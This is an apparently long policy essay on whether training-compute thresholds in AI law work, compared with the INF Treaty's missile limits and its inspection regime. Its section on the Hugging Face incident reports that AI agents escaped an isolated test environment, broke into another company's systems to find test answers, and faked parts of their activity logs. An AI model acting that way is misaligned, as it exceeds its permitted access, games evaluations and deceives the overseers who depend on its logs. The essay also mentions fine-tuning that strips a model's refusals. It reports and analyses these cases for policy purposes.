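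In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says that McCandlish's total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. This answers the easiest objection, that Anthropic had left out the part of training that grew fastest.

Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26 operations. His reading of the statement is sound. He guesses that the Mythos and Fable models did use more. He also thinks Anthropic may have distilled one of the smaller models partly from a larger one, in which case the smaller model's own total would understate the compute it depended on. The statement shows that a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some frontier models, but it leaves open whether the best model still took the most compute. McCandlish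 still considers compute an important foundation of AI research.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to *Perplexity and Intelligence* by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). Pachocki had released OpenAI's loss figures and proposed that developers use loss in setting common limits on their progress.

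Kaplan's examples compare pre-training loss with a score on AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
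| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though the two models have almost the same loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the two companies measure loss on different data and that the capability tests used different settings for the models. Claude's loss therefore cannot be compared with GPT's, and a gap of a few points in test scores may mean little.

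A larger problem with using the examples against compute thresholds is that they rely on pre-training loss rather than compute. Pre-training loss excludes reinforcement learning by design, while the three American state laws count the operations used for it. If OpenAI used a lot of compute on reinforcement learning for o3, then o3's total under those laws was well above GPT-4o's, and ranking the two models by compute would have put them in the right order. The pair is still good evidence against a limit on pre-training compute alone.

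GPT-4.5 was larger than its predecessors and had the lowest loss of the four, yet it scored below both o1 and o3. The ranking does not depend on Anthropic's index. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, below even o1-mini, a small model that scores 2.16 when set to reason at length. If GPT-4.5 also took the most compute in total, which seems likely, then OpenAI's most capable model in early 2025 was not the one trained with the most compute. Companies usually keep these totals secret, so outsiders cannot be sure.

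Kaplan chose his examples to make a point. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov more systematically compared 19 models with downloadable weights, released from January 2025 to July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its loss before reasoning training. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (between 4.8 and 9.0, with 95 per cent confidence). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so roughly half of their progress came from something that loss does not measure.

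Two kinds of progress can weaken a compute threshold. Developers get more capability from a given loss, as Ivanov found, and they also reach a given loss with less compute. The first kind takes some compute for reinforcement learning, but a rule that counts those operations gives each one the same weight, however much capability it adds.

### The faster fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's figures give the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same unpublished sample of the company's own code. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is about seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of between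 four and ten times (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

The acceleration alone cannot show whether compute is a good proxy, because a lower loss can come from a larger run or from a better method. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the acceleration to both. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. In early 2026 it solved the problem, applied its accumulated research all at once, and then made its runs larger on hardware it already had. Part of the fall in loss would therefore follow from the ordinary scaling law, and part from a sudden rise in algorithmic efficiency. Separating the two would require the compute total for each model.

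There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI governance, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Ord has also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make them look better on a sample of code than they are in general. With Ivanov's models, the result hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead, which is some reassurance. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than that of OpenAI's.

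The clearest lesson is that loss and capability can change at very different rates. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became far more capable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast during that period, starting in April 2024. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In 2026 loss fell quickly, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching jump.

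On 5 December three METR researchers offered a possible explanation. Models may differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and progress in that skill could raise test scores while loss hardly changes. If they are right, a regulator who knew a model's loss exactly would still not know how well it uses a long answer, and compute is a less direct measure of that skill than loss is.

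### Hooker's critique and the defence

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds well before this evidence appeared. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger models are always better and whether reaching a certain amount of compute changes how risky a model is. She concluded that the thresholds of the time were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. She also argued that regulators overestimated how well anyone could predict which abilities would emerge at which scale.

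Hooker also noted that no model in use in 2024 met the American order's criteria. The threshold was based on a belief about what future models would do. The 1987 negotiators, by contrast, listed only missiles that already existed and whose purpose both governments knew.

The question about a particular amount of compute is the weaker part of the critique. A threshold can be somewhat arbitrary, as 500 km is for missiles, and still work if the things above it are reliably more dangerous than the things below. Hooker's point about change is much stronger, because it means that this order can reverse, as the Claude models and Grok-3 suggest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute.

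Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, which turns the essay into advice for policymakers, recommends thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations, and other measures alongside compute. Most supporters of compute thresholds would accept all of this. Heim and Koessler think it is misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, since each supplements the other.

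The defenders' main reply, made in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, is that although smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. They conclude that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest training runs, and that a regulator should watch those. The description of the leading models was fair when Transformer published it, when GPT-4 was the standard of comparison.

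The link between training compute and capability is less secure now. GPT-4.5 is a probable exception, and Anthropic advanced the frontier with models below a compute threshold that other developers had crossed more than a year earlier. But compute is still of some use as a guide. With the same training recipe, more compute still produces a better model, and if Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models are also its largest. Compute probably still narrows the search from thousands of models to a few dozen, which is enough for a first filter.

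The defence works only for a threshold that moves with the largest runs, and only for dangers that nobody has met yet. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations turns out to be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Two years later, at g = 3, developers can build an equally dangerous model with about 10^25. Models of that size are by then far from the frontier, so a regulator who watches only the largest runs no longer looks at them. An SS-20 threatened Paris as much ten years after its first deployment as on the day it arrived, whatever newer missiles could do, and the treaty's limits still covered it.

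## How dangerous capability can arise below a compute threshold

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train any given capability each year, so a dangerous capability can eventually fall below a fixed threshold. Developers can also build a strong system below the threshold today, using methods that most of them already use to save money. They can train a small model on a large one's answers, adapt a model that someone else has trained, let a model work longer on each question, or build a model that does only one job. These methods are generally lawful, and developers can use them without intending to evade the threshold. A company could also break the law by concealing a training run or dividing it up, which is a matter for enforcement.

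### Training a small model on a large one's answers

In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a strong model, the teacher, and trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce them. Companies routinely distill their own models because the student is faster and cheaper to run. The student learns quickly because the teacher's answers are more consistent than ordinary web text and often include the intermediate steps.

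Suppose a company starts with an open model of 8 billion parameters that its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that training took 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The company then uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate 10 billion tokens of worked answers, which takes about 8 × 10^21 operations, and trains the smaller model on them, which takes another 5 × 10^20. The total is about 7.3 × 10^23 operations, or 7 per cent of the EU's threshold and less than 1 per cent of California's.

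This total leaves out the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Meta used to train the teacher. With those included, the student would be well above the EU's threshold. The EU's definition does count the operations used to write the synthetic data, but in this example training the teacher took more than 4,000 times as many. If the company buys the answers from a model whose developer keeps the parameter count secret, it can only guess how much compute went into writing them.

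A student model usually remains weaker than its teacher, especially on tasks the training examples did not cover, so distillation mostly spreads abilities that a larger model already has. This partly supports compute thresholds, because a regulator who had properly examined the teacher would know what to look for in its students. But nobody has to examine the teacher if it is itself below the threshold or its developer is in a country without a compute-threshold law.

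### Adapting a model that somebody else trained

Fine-tuning costs even less. Training an open model of 70 billion parameters on another billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or about $300 of chip time at the price Heim and Koessler estimated for 2024. This adds little general knowledge, but it can turn a model that knows some chemistry or programming into one that reliably applies that knowledge to a particular task.

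Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, but a user who has a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing. Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments might regulate models in use, that fine-tuning defeats the controls inside a model but that controls on a provider's platform can survive it. Platform controls do not help when the user runs a downloaded model on private hardware. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that "the genie is out of the bottle" because there are so many open models that anyone can download and alter.

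Lawmakers have paid more attention to fine-tuning than to the other methods, but mainly when it is done on a very large scale. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the EU's one-third rule takes effect at 2.1 × 10^24 operations, about 5,000 times as many as in the example. The American state laws likewise do not cover anyone who lightly fine-tunes another company's model.

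A $300 modification would have met neither of the tests for fine-tuning in SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024. The bill set an initial compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million at the average market price of cloud computing. At Heim and Koessler's price, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $21 million, so a developer who crossed the compute threshold would also have met the cost test.

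It is hard to see how a count of operations could catch a modification that makes a model dangerous. If a law counted the original model's training compute toward every modified version, a student who spent an afternoon adapting a large open model would have the same duties as the company that built it. If it counted only the new compute, almost every modification would be negligible. The EU's one-third rule is a compromise that avoids the first problem but not the second.

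### More computation for each answer

A model can also do better on a hard problem if it has more time to reason before answering, or to make many attempts and keep the best. With longer reasoning, o1-mini scored slightly above the much larger GPT-4.5.

The arithmetic of repeated attempts is simple. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

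P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, 50 independent attempts give a 92 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The real gain is smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not fully independent. The user also has to recognise the right answer. This is easy for a program that either runs or crashes, or a proof that a computer can check, but much harder for a laboratory procedure, where each test takes days and uses up materials. More inference compute is therefore likely to help more with hacking than with biology, though this is an inference from the calculation and not an experimental result.

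These attempts use very little compute compared with training. If the model uses 50 billion parameters per token and writes 10,000 tokens on each attempt, 50 attempts take 5 × 10^16 operations. A user could make 50 attempts at each of two billion problems before reaching 10^26 operations.

Ansari describes a hypothetical capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but might need only 10^24 if it can sample repeatedly or reason for longer. The size of this reduction will vary widely between tasks. But if a hundredfold reduction holds for even a few dangerous tasks, a model trained with a tenth of the compute set by the EU's threshold could do what lawmakers expected only from one at California's threshold. Developers get a similar effect from scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act repeatedly without waiting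 for a person.

Ansari points out that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American order covers inference. The three state laws count only training and later modifications. So if a model makes a thousand attempts at a task during reinforcement learning, those operations count towards its total, but they don't if it makes the same attempts for a customer.

Adding inference compute to the total would not help much. The extra compute for one dangerous task is far too small to push a model over the threshold, and the sum over all users would mostly measure the model's popularity. The European Commission can consider a model's tools and autonomy when it decides whether to classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but the states have no equivalent.

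### Specialised models and the "LLM Mirage"

A specialised model needs less compute because its developer spends all of it on one job, so it may fall below a threshold even when its compute is fully counted. The state laws exempt such models however large they are, since they apply only to foundation models. President Biden's order addressed this in only one field, setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its main one, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. That threshold ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

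Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, make specialised models central to a broader criticism of American policy. The mirage, in their account, is the belief that threats to national security grow with the compute used to train large language models (LLMs). They argue that this belief arose gradually. Researchers found that compute was a practical bottleneck for frontier research, and officials liked compute because chips are countable and come from few suppliers. Policymakers then began to treat this research bottleneck as a measure of how useful a model is as a weapon.

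Gupta and Reddie's best example comes from Ukraine, whose military uses models with millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200, one of the company's data-centre chips. Gupta and Reddie also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. An object detector of this kind does not need the broad abilities of a language model, and the compute used to train it would be far below any threshold.

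One proposal would define AI weaponization by its effects. Whatever its training compute, a system would qualify if somebody intentionally used it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or if it was immediately capable of causing such harm. It would also qualify if it gave one side a decisive advantage in a conflict or materially helped somebody to achieve such effects. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets would not qualify, but a model that needed only a trivial change would.

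Gupta and Reddie are right that a weapon does not require frontier-scale training. But California and the EU wrote their laws because they were worried about general-purpose models that could give many people expert help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, not to regulate drones. A detector that recognises warships can't give that help, and governments already have other laws for military equipment. A compute threshold that misses a targeting system may therefore still be a reasonable filter for general-purpose models, even though it is a bad weapons law.

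They also cite two Chinese models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained them on chips that complied with American export controls. This shows the weakness of limiting the performance of each chip. The EU and the American states use a different threshold, the total number of operations used in training, which this evidence does not establish for either model.

The proposed definition would also be hard to apply. Almost any language model can write propaganda aimed at a particular group, so the clause on psychological harm could cover thousands of models unless a regulator set a demanding test. Officials could test for an immediate capability only once a model existed, whereas a developer can estimate training compute beforehand. Gupta and Reddie want continually updated benchmarks to serve as the tests. They would use the results partly to justify changes to disclosure thresholds,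 so they do not reject thresholds altogether.

Gupta and Reddie's political argument is harder to answer. They think US export controls were easy to reverse because nobody had specified what harm the controls should prevent, so officials did not need to show that the harm had become less likely. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that restricted exports of chips and trained models, largely by compute, and within four months it announced that it would withdraw the framework. In December the government allowed sales of H200-class chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. A precise definition of the harm would not have guaranteed that the controls lasted, since the United States left the INF Treaty despite its exact limits. But to justify leaving, American officials first had to argue that a particular Russian missile had flown to a range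 the treaty prohibited.

### Harm with cheap and open models

Recent evidence from cybercrime is mixed. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models.

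The agency found that attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but it did not find new kinds of attack. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is evidence that inexpensive models can increase ordinary crime, and weaker evidence that they can do what only the best models could do a year ago. Open models can also be large, and the resold access could have been to models of any size.

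A large number of ordinary attacks can still do great damage, but California's definition of catastrophic risk applies to each incident separately. A thousand unrelated break-ins at $2 million each would cost twice the law's $1 billion cutoff and still not meet the definition, even if every attacker had used a model above the compute threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

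In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack with their safety filters off when they escaped the isolated test environment and went looking for the answers to the test.

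OpenAI did not have to report this incident to California under SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold", referring to the seriousness of the incident rather than the threshold of 10^26 operations. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local says that developers must also report dangerously deceptive behaviour, but again only outside an evaluation. Without that exclusion, OpenAI might have had to report the incident, because outside investigators found that some of the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

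A lower compute threshold would therefore have made no difference. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but that bill also had a threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it, arguing that focusing on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". His objection also applies to SB 53, but the Hugging Face case is not an example of it, because the state had no right to a report even though the models were advanced and came from one of the largest developers.

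Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed cases in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those either. The compute threshold could be a second reason that a future case is not covered, because the duty to report applies only to frontier models. If the model involved had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, its developer would not have to report the incident, however serious the consequences.

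In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom issued an order on AI safety, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). Its preamble cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols.

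The resulting review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the emergency office and four outside advisers. The Governor of California published its main recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of letting them write their own, and would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and keep a verified way to shut their models down, which the state could order them to use in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

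The wider reporting duty addresses the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. The phrase "all AI companies" matters more for models below the threshold. If legislators took it literally, a small developer would need independent tests at every stage, which could cost more than training the model. Legislators will probably look for a way to exempt most developers, most obviously by compute or revenue. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, published eight days before the review, likewise treats which companies to cover as a choice California still has to make.

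The shutdown power would work best for models that run on their developers' own computers. An order to a developer would not delete the copies of an open model that other people had already downloaded.

None of this is law yet. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations.

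### What lies below each line

Makers of tactical missiles under the INF Treaty and developers of models under 10^26 operations can both legally work in the open and improve their products as much as they like within the limit. They differ in what they can achieve within it. The comparison that follows is an inference from the two histories.

A model below a compute threshold may solve in fifty attempts a problem that a larger model solves in one, provided someone can check the answers. The user needs only a rented server to run it. By contrast, an army cannot hit a city 2,000 km away with missiles that have a range of 400 km, however many it fires, unless it has territory near the target to launch them from.

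A model below the threshold can also acquire abilities from one above it through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. The Soviet Union had no similar way to use the flights of an SS-20 to extend the range of a tactical missile.

Specialisation has a closer equivalent among missiles, which is trading warhead weight for range. The imaginary missile flew about 450 km with a 900 kg warhead and about 625 km with one half as heavy. A specialised model similarly gives up most abilities to get better at one. The treaty would have banned the missile once it flew 625 km in a test, because the treaty regulated by range. A compute threshold would not respond to the specialised model's greater ability, because the model's training compute stays the same whatever it turns out to be able to do.

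A model below the threshold can replace one above it only to a limited extent. A distilled model may lack some of its teacher's knowledge, repeated attempts help only if there is a reliable way to check the results, and a specialised model is of little use outside its field. The largest models may well remain the first to acquire a new dangerous ability. But these limits vary from task to task and shift as methods improve. In 1988, a planner could measure on a map that no missile with a range under 500 km could hit London from East Germany. By contrast, someone has to test a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations to find out what it cannot do, and even then a better scaffold or a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning could change the answer.

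## What inspectors could check: missiles, chips and data centres

A compute threshold works only if somebody knows how many operations a developer has used. Under the laws now in force, developers do their own counting, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking the result. The governments that signed the INF Treaty relied much less on each other's word. The U.S. State Department describes their system of checks as the most detailed and stringent in nuclear arms control up to that time.

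### Declaring, counting and destroying

The checks started from a list in a memorandum attached to the treaty, in which each country declared all its missiles in the two banned classes, with their launchers and equipment, as of 1 November 1987. Each country also gave the location of every base, factory, store and training site. The entry for Greenham Common in England, for example, lists 101 cruise missiles and 29 launchers and gives the base's coordinates to the second of arc. The two countries updated these figures every six months and reported each missile transfer within 48 hours of the missile's arrival.

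Until the deadline for destroying intermediate-range missiles, the treaty allowed them only at declared sites or in transit between those sites, and each transit could last no more than 25 days. An SS-20 anywhere else was therefore a violation, even while hundreds of others were still legal.

Inspectors checked the list on site in July and August 1988. American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to the official American history that FAS reproduces. Together they recorded 7,681 items. An American team also went to six Soviet sites, picked one missile of each type at random, and measured and weighed it. A Soviet team did the same with the American missiles. Inspectors could then identify a banned missile by its size and weight.

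Inspectors then had to watch the missiles being destroyed. Each country could destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them in the first six months, and it took the rest apart at agreed sites. According to FAS, 129 American inspection teams took part in this work over three years, the largest deployment of inspectors under the treaty.

Each country could also make 185 short-notice inspections: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. A team of up to ten people flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see. The hosts had nine hours to get the team there, and the visit could last 24 hours. Each country made all 60 of the inspections it was allowed in the first three years.

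By the time the right to inspect ended in May 2001, the two sides had conducted 1,391 inspections of all kinds. The United States conducted 851 and the Soviet Union and its successors 540, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. An earlier agreement on observing military exercises had led to five inspections in 1987, its first year. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, by the inspection agency's historian, Harahan, records that American officials expected the work under the INF treaty to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

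These visits could miss a factory that was still making banned missiles, so each country could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk, in the Urals, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20. The Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where a company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The inspectors watched the gates day and night and patrolled the perimeter, but they could not enter the plants. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse at Votkinsk, wrote that the Americans worked 12-hour shifts and lived on about two and a half acres. She wrote that they could leave only under escort and had to ask a day ahead.

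Satellites covered the rest of the country. Article XII barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding missiles from them, though bases could still use ordinary shelters and camouflage. For up to three years, each government could also ask the other six times a year to open the roofs at a base for mobile intercontinental missiles. The hosts had six hours to move the missiles into the open and had to leave them there until twelve hours after the request. Disagreements went to the Special Verification Commission, which had met more than 20 times by 2001. Its first sessions dealt mostly with practical matters, such as what equipment inspectors could bring.

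### The permitted missile that resembled a banned one

The plant at Votkinsk also assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile whose first stage resembled the SS-20's, and the Soviet Union meant to keep making it. The SS-25 left the plant in a sealed canister similar in size and weight to the SS-20's, on a similar railcar. The clearest difference was inside the canister, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was 3.07 metres long, against 2.87 for the SS-20's, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. American negotiators worried that the Soviet Union would ship SS-20s in SS-25 canisters, and ruling this out depended on a 20-centimetre difference that could not be seen from outside.

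Soviet negotiators suggested the solution themselves. Inspectors could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, then use an imaging device to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. The Americans built an X-ray machine called CargoScan for this. Eight times a year, inspectors could also choose a canister and have it opened.

Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles a year and inspectors opened eight canisters. If one missile was a disguised SS-20, they had a 10 per cent chance of opening its canister. If ten were, they had a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. The openings could miss a single missile, which would have made no military difference, but within a year or two they would have exposed an attempt to rebuild the SS-20 force, even without the X-rays.

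The CargoScan X-ray scanner came into regular use only in March 1990, 21 months after the treaty took effect and after a dispute over its use. Soviet officials had questioned the safety of the X-rays and objected to how the Americans stored the magnetic tapes. On 1 March a railcar left the plant, and the Soviets would not let it through the scanner. It stood in a shed under American observation for more than a week. The Soviets then opened the canister for the inspectors, took the railcar away, and sent out two more without X-rays. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, and after five days of talks they agreed on changes to the procedure. FAS calls this the one major exception to an otherwise orderly record.

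The same confusion could arise at the missile bases, because the Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases for the SS-25. Inspectors there used a neutron detector to tell the missiles apart. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 one, so their canisters emitted different numbers of neutrons. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both missiles to get reference figures. A missile whose reading was within 50 per cent of the SS-25 figure counted as legal, and the hosts had to open the canister of any other. The inspectors could also have one canister opened at random whatever the readings were, as FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains. The two countries later reused the detector, for a different purpose, under their treaties on strategic arms, according to Sandia Lab News.

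### One missile was enough

From June 1991 the treaty allowed no SS-20s except a few disabled ones kept for display, such as the one in the Smithsonian's Air and Space Museum in Washington, so a photograph of any other would have proved a violation. The treaty does not give this as a reason for a total ban, but it follows from Articles IV and V, which left neither country any usable missile of the banned types after the deadlines.

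A ceiling is harder to check than a total ban. At Reykjavik in 1986 the two leaders had discussed letting each side keep 100 warheads, the equivalent of 33 SS-20s. To show a violation under that limit, an inspector who found an SS-20 would have had to know where 33 others were at the same moment. Factory-gate monitoring seems to date from this stage of the negotiations. A former inspector recalls in The American Conservative that it "wasn't even supposed to exist" and traces it to an early Soviet wish to keep some SS-20s. If some had been permitted, inspectors would have had to count every new missile. Once all were banned, inspectors needed to stay at Votkinsk only because of the SS-25.

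Setting the limit at zero also removed any need to keep spare parts, training units or repair shops, so a crew had no legitimate reason to practise with an SS-20 launcher. It didn't help when the two governments disagreed about a missile's capabilities, as they later did over the range of the 9M729.

Compliance with a compute threshold is especially hard to check because chips that can train a model with 10^26 operations are legal, as are the data centres that hold them and nearly everything people do there. No single object an inspector found would prove a violation unless the treaty also limited hardware, as some drafts would by capping the size of a cluster.

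### What can be seen of a training run

A large data centre is hard to hide completely because it needs a building, cooling, a heavy power supply and thousands of chips that only a few factories in the world can make. Suppose inspectors find one that draws 100 megawatts and learn from import records that it holds 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips would together perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and take 29 days to reach 10^26 operations.

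The inspectors then know that the site could train a model above California's threshold in a month, but not whether it did. In that month, the chips could instead have been used to train ten models with 10^25 operations each, answer customers' questions or simulate the climate, for a similar electricity bill. Even if the inspectors knew that all the chips were used to train one model, from outside they could tell a legal run of 9 × 10^25 operations from an illegal one of 1.1 × 10^26 only by its length, 26 days rather than 32.

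As with the SS-25, the same facility can produce both a permitted product and a forbidden one. But Soviet engineers would have had to redesign the missile to shorten a rocket stage by 20 centimetres, while an AI developer can slow down a training run, interrupt it or spread it over several sites.

The purpose of a run leaves even less of a trace. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspections rest on physical measurements, which trained experts can compare with an objective standard. Their example is the neutron detector, though they overstate the case a little when they call the SS-20 and SS-25 "externally identical". They argue that no comparable instrument can detect that an AI system will be harmful before it does harm. This is one reason to regulate compute, since the number of operations is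 at least a physical fact, even if nobody outside the data centre can measure it yet.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give inspectors two tasks. They have to confirm that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and that no undeclared computing took place in known or hidden data centres. Verification of the INF Treaty had the same two parts, with counts at declared sites for the first and satellites for the second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers rogue data centres difficult to find and recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead.

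### An early and hopeful comparison

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an earlier paper by Mauricio Baker, the 2025 work's lead author, appeared when compute thresholds were only beginning to enter law. It reviewed three groups of agreements: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those banning nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest system of checks had no known major failure; for the arsenal limits, that system included the INF Treaty's checks.

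International inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon while under inspection. Governments strengthened the system after these failures. Baker concludes from this that strong checks usually grow out of weak ones. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for the more important intercontinental missiles.

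For AI, Baker considers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, with checks built into the chips themselves. The main obstacles would be secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent. States have accepted similar burdens before. Almost all disclose where their nuclear power plants are, and the two superpowers disclosed their missile bases. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as inspecting nuclear facilities, or less. Baker concludes that the difficulties could be reduced to a level governments have managed before if engineers develop affordable ways of checking chips without exposing what runs on them, and if governments set up a first, incomplete inspection system that they can extend quickly in a crisis.

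The argument depends mostly on its two conditions, and neither has been met. Baker also chose favourable cases, since the members of those treaties did agree on inspections. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and finds that nearly 40 per cent provide for no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The INF Treaty belongs to a short period when rivals were both frightened enough and trusting enough to admit each other's inspectors.

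### What is ready and what needs years

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table lists those most directly relevant to counting operations. The comparisons with the treaty are inferences.

| Check | What it would show | Nearest thing in the INF Treaty | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | chips present, condition of the site | short-notice inspections | usable now |
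| Cloud companies' billing records | chip-hours that each customer used | exchange of data | usable now |
| Power readings | rough scale of activity | satellites | usable now, but only as a coarse signal |
| Register of chips, with location checks | where the chips are | exchange of data | near term |
| Counters inside the chip | operations performed | none | needs research |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | whether the declared run took place | opening a canister at random | needs research |

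The checks at the top of the table show that a site is capable of breaking the rule. Only the checks at the bottom come close to showing that a site has broken it, and engineers have not finished developing those.

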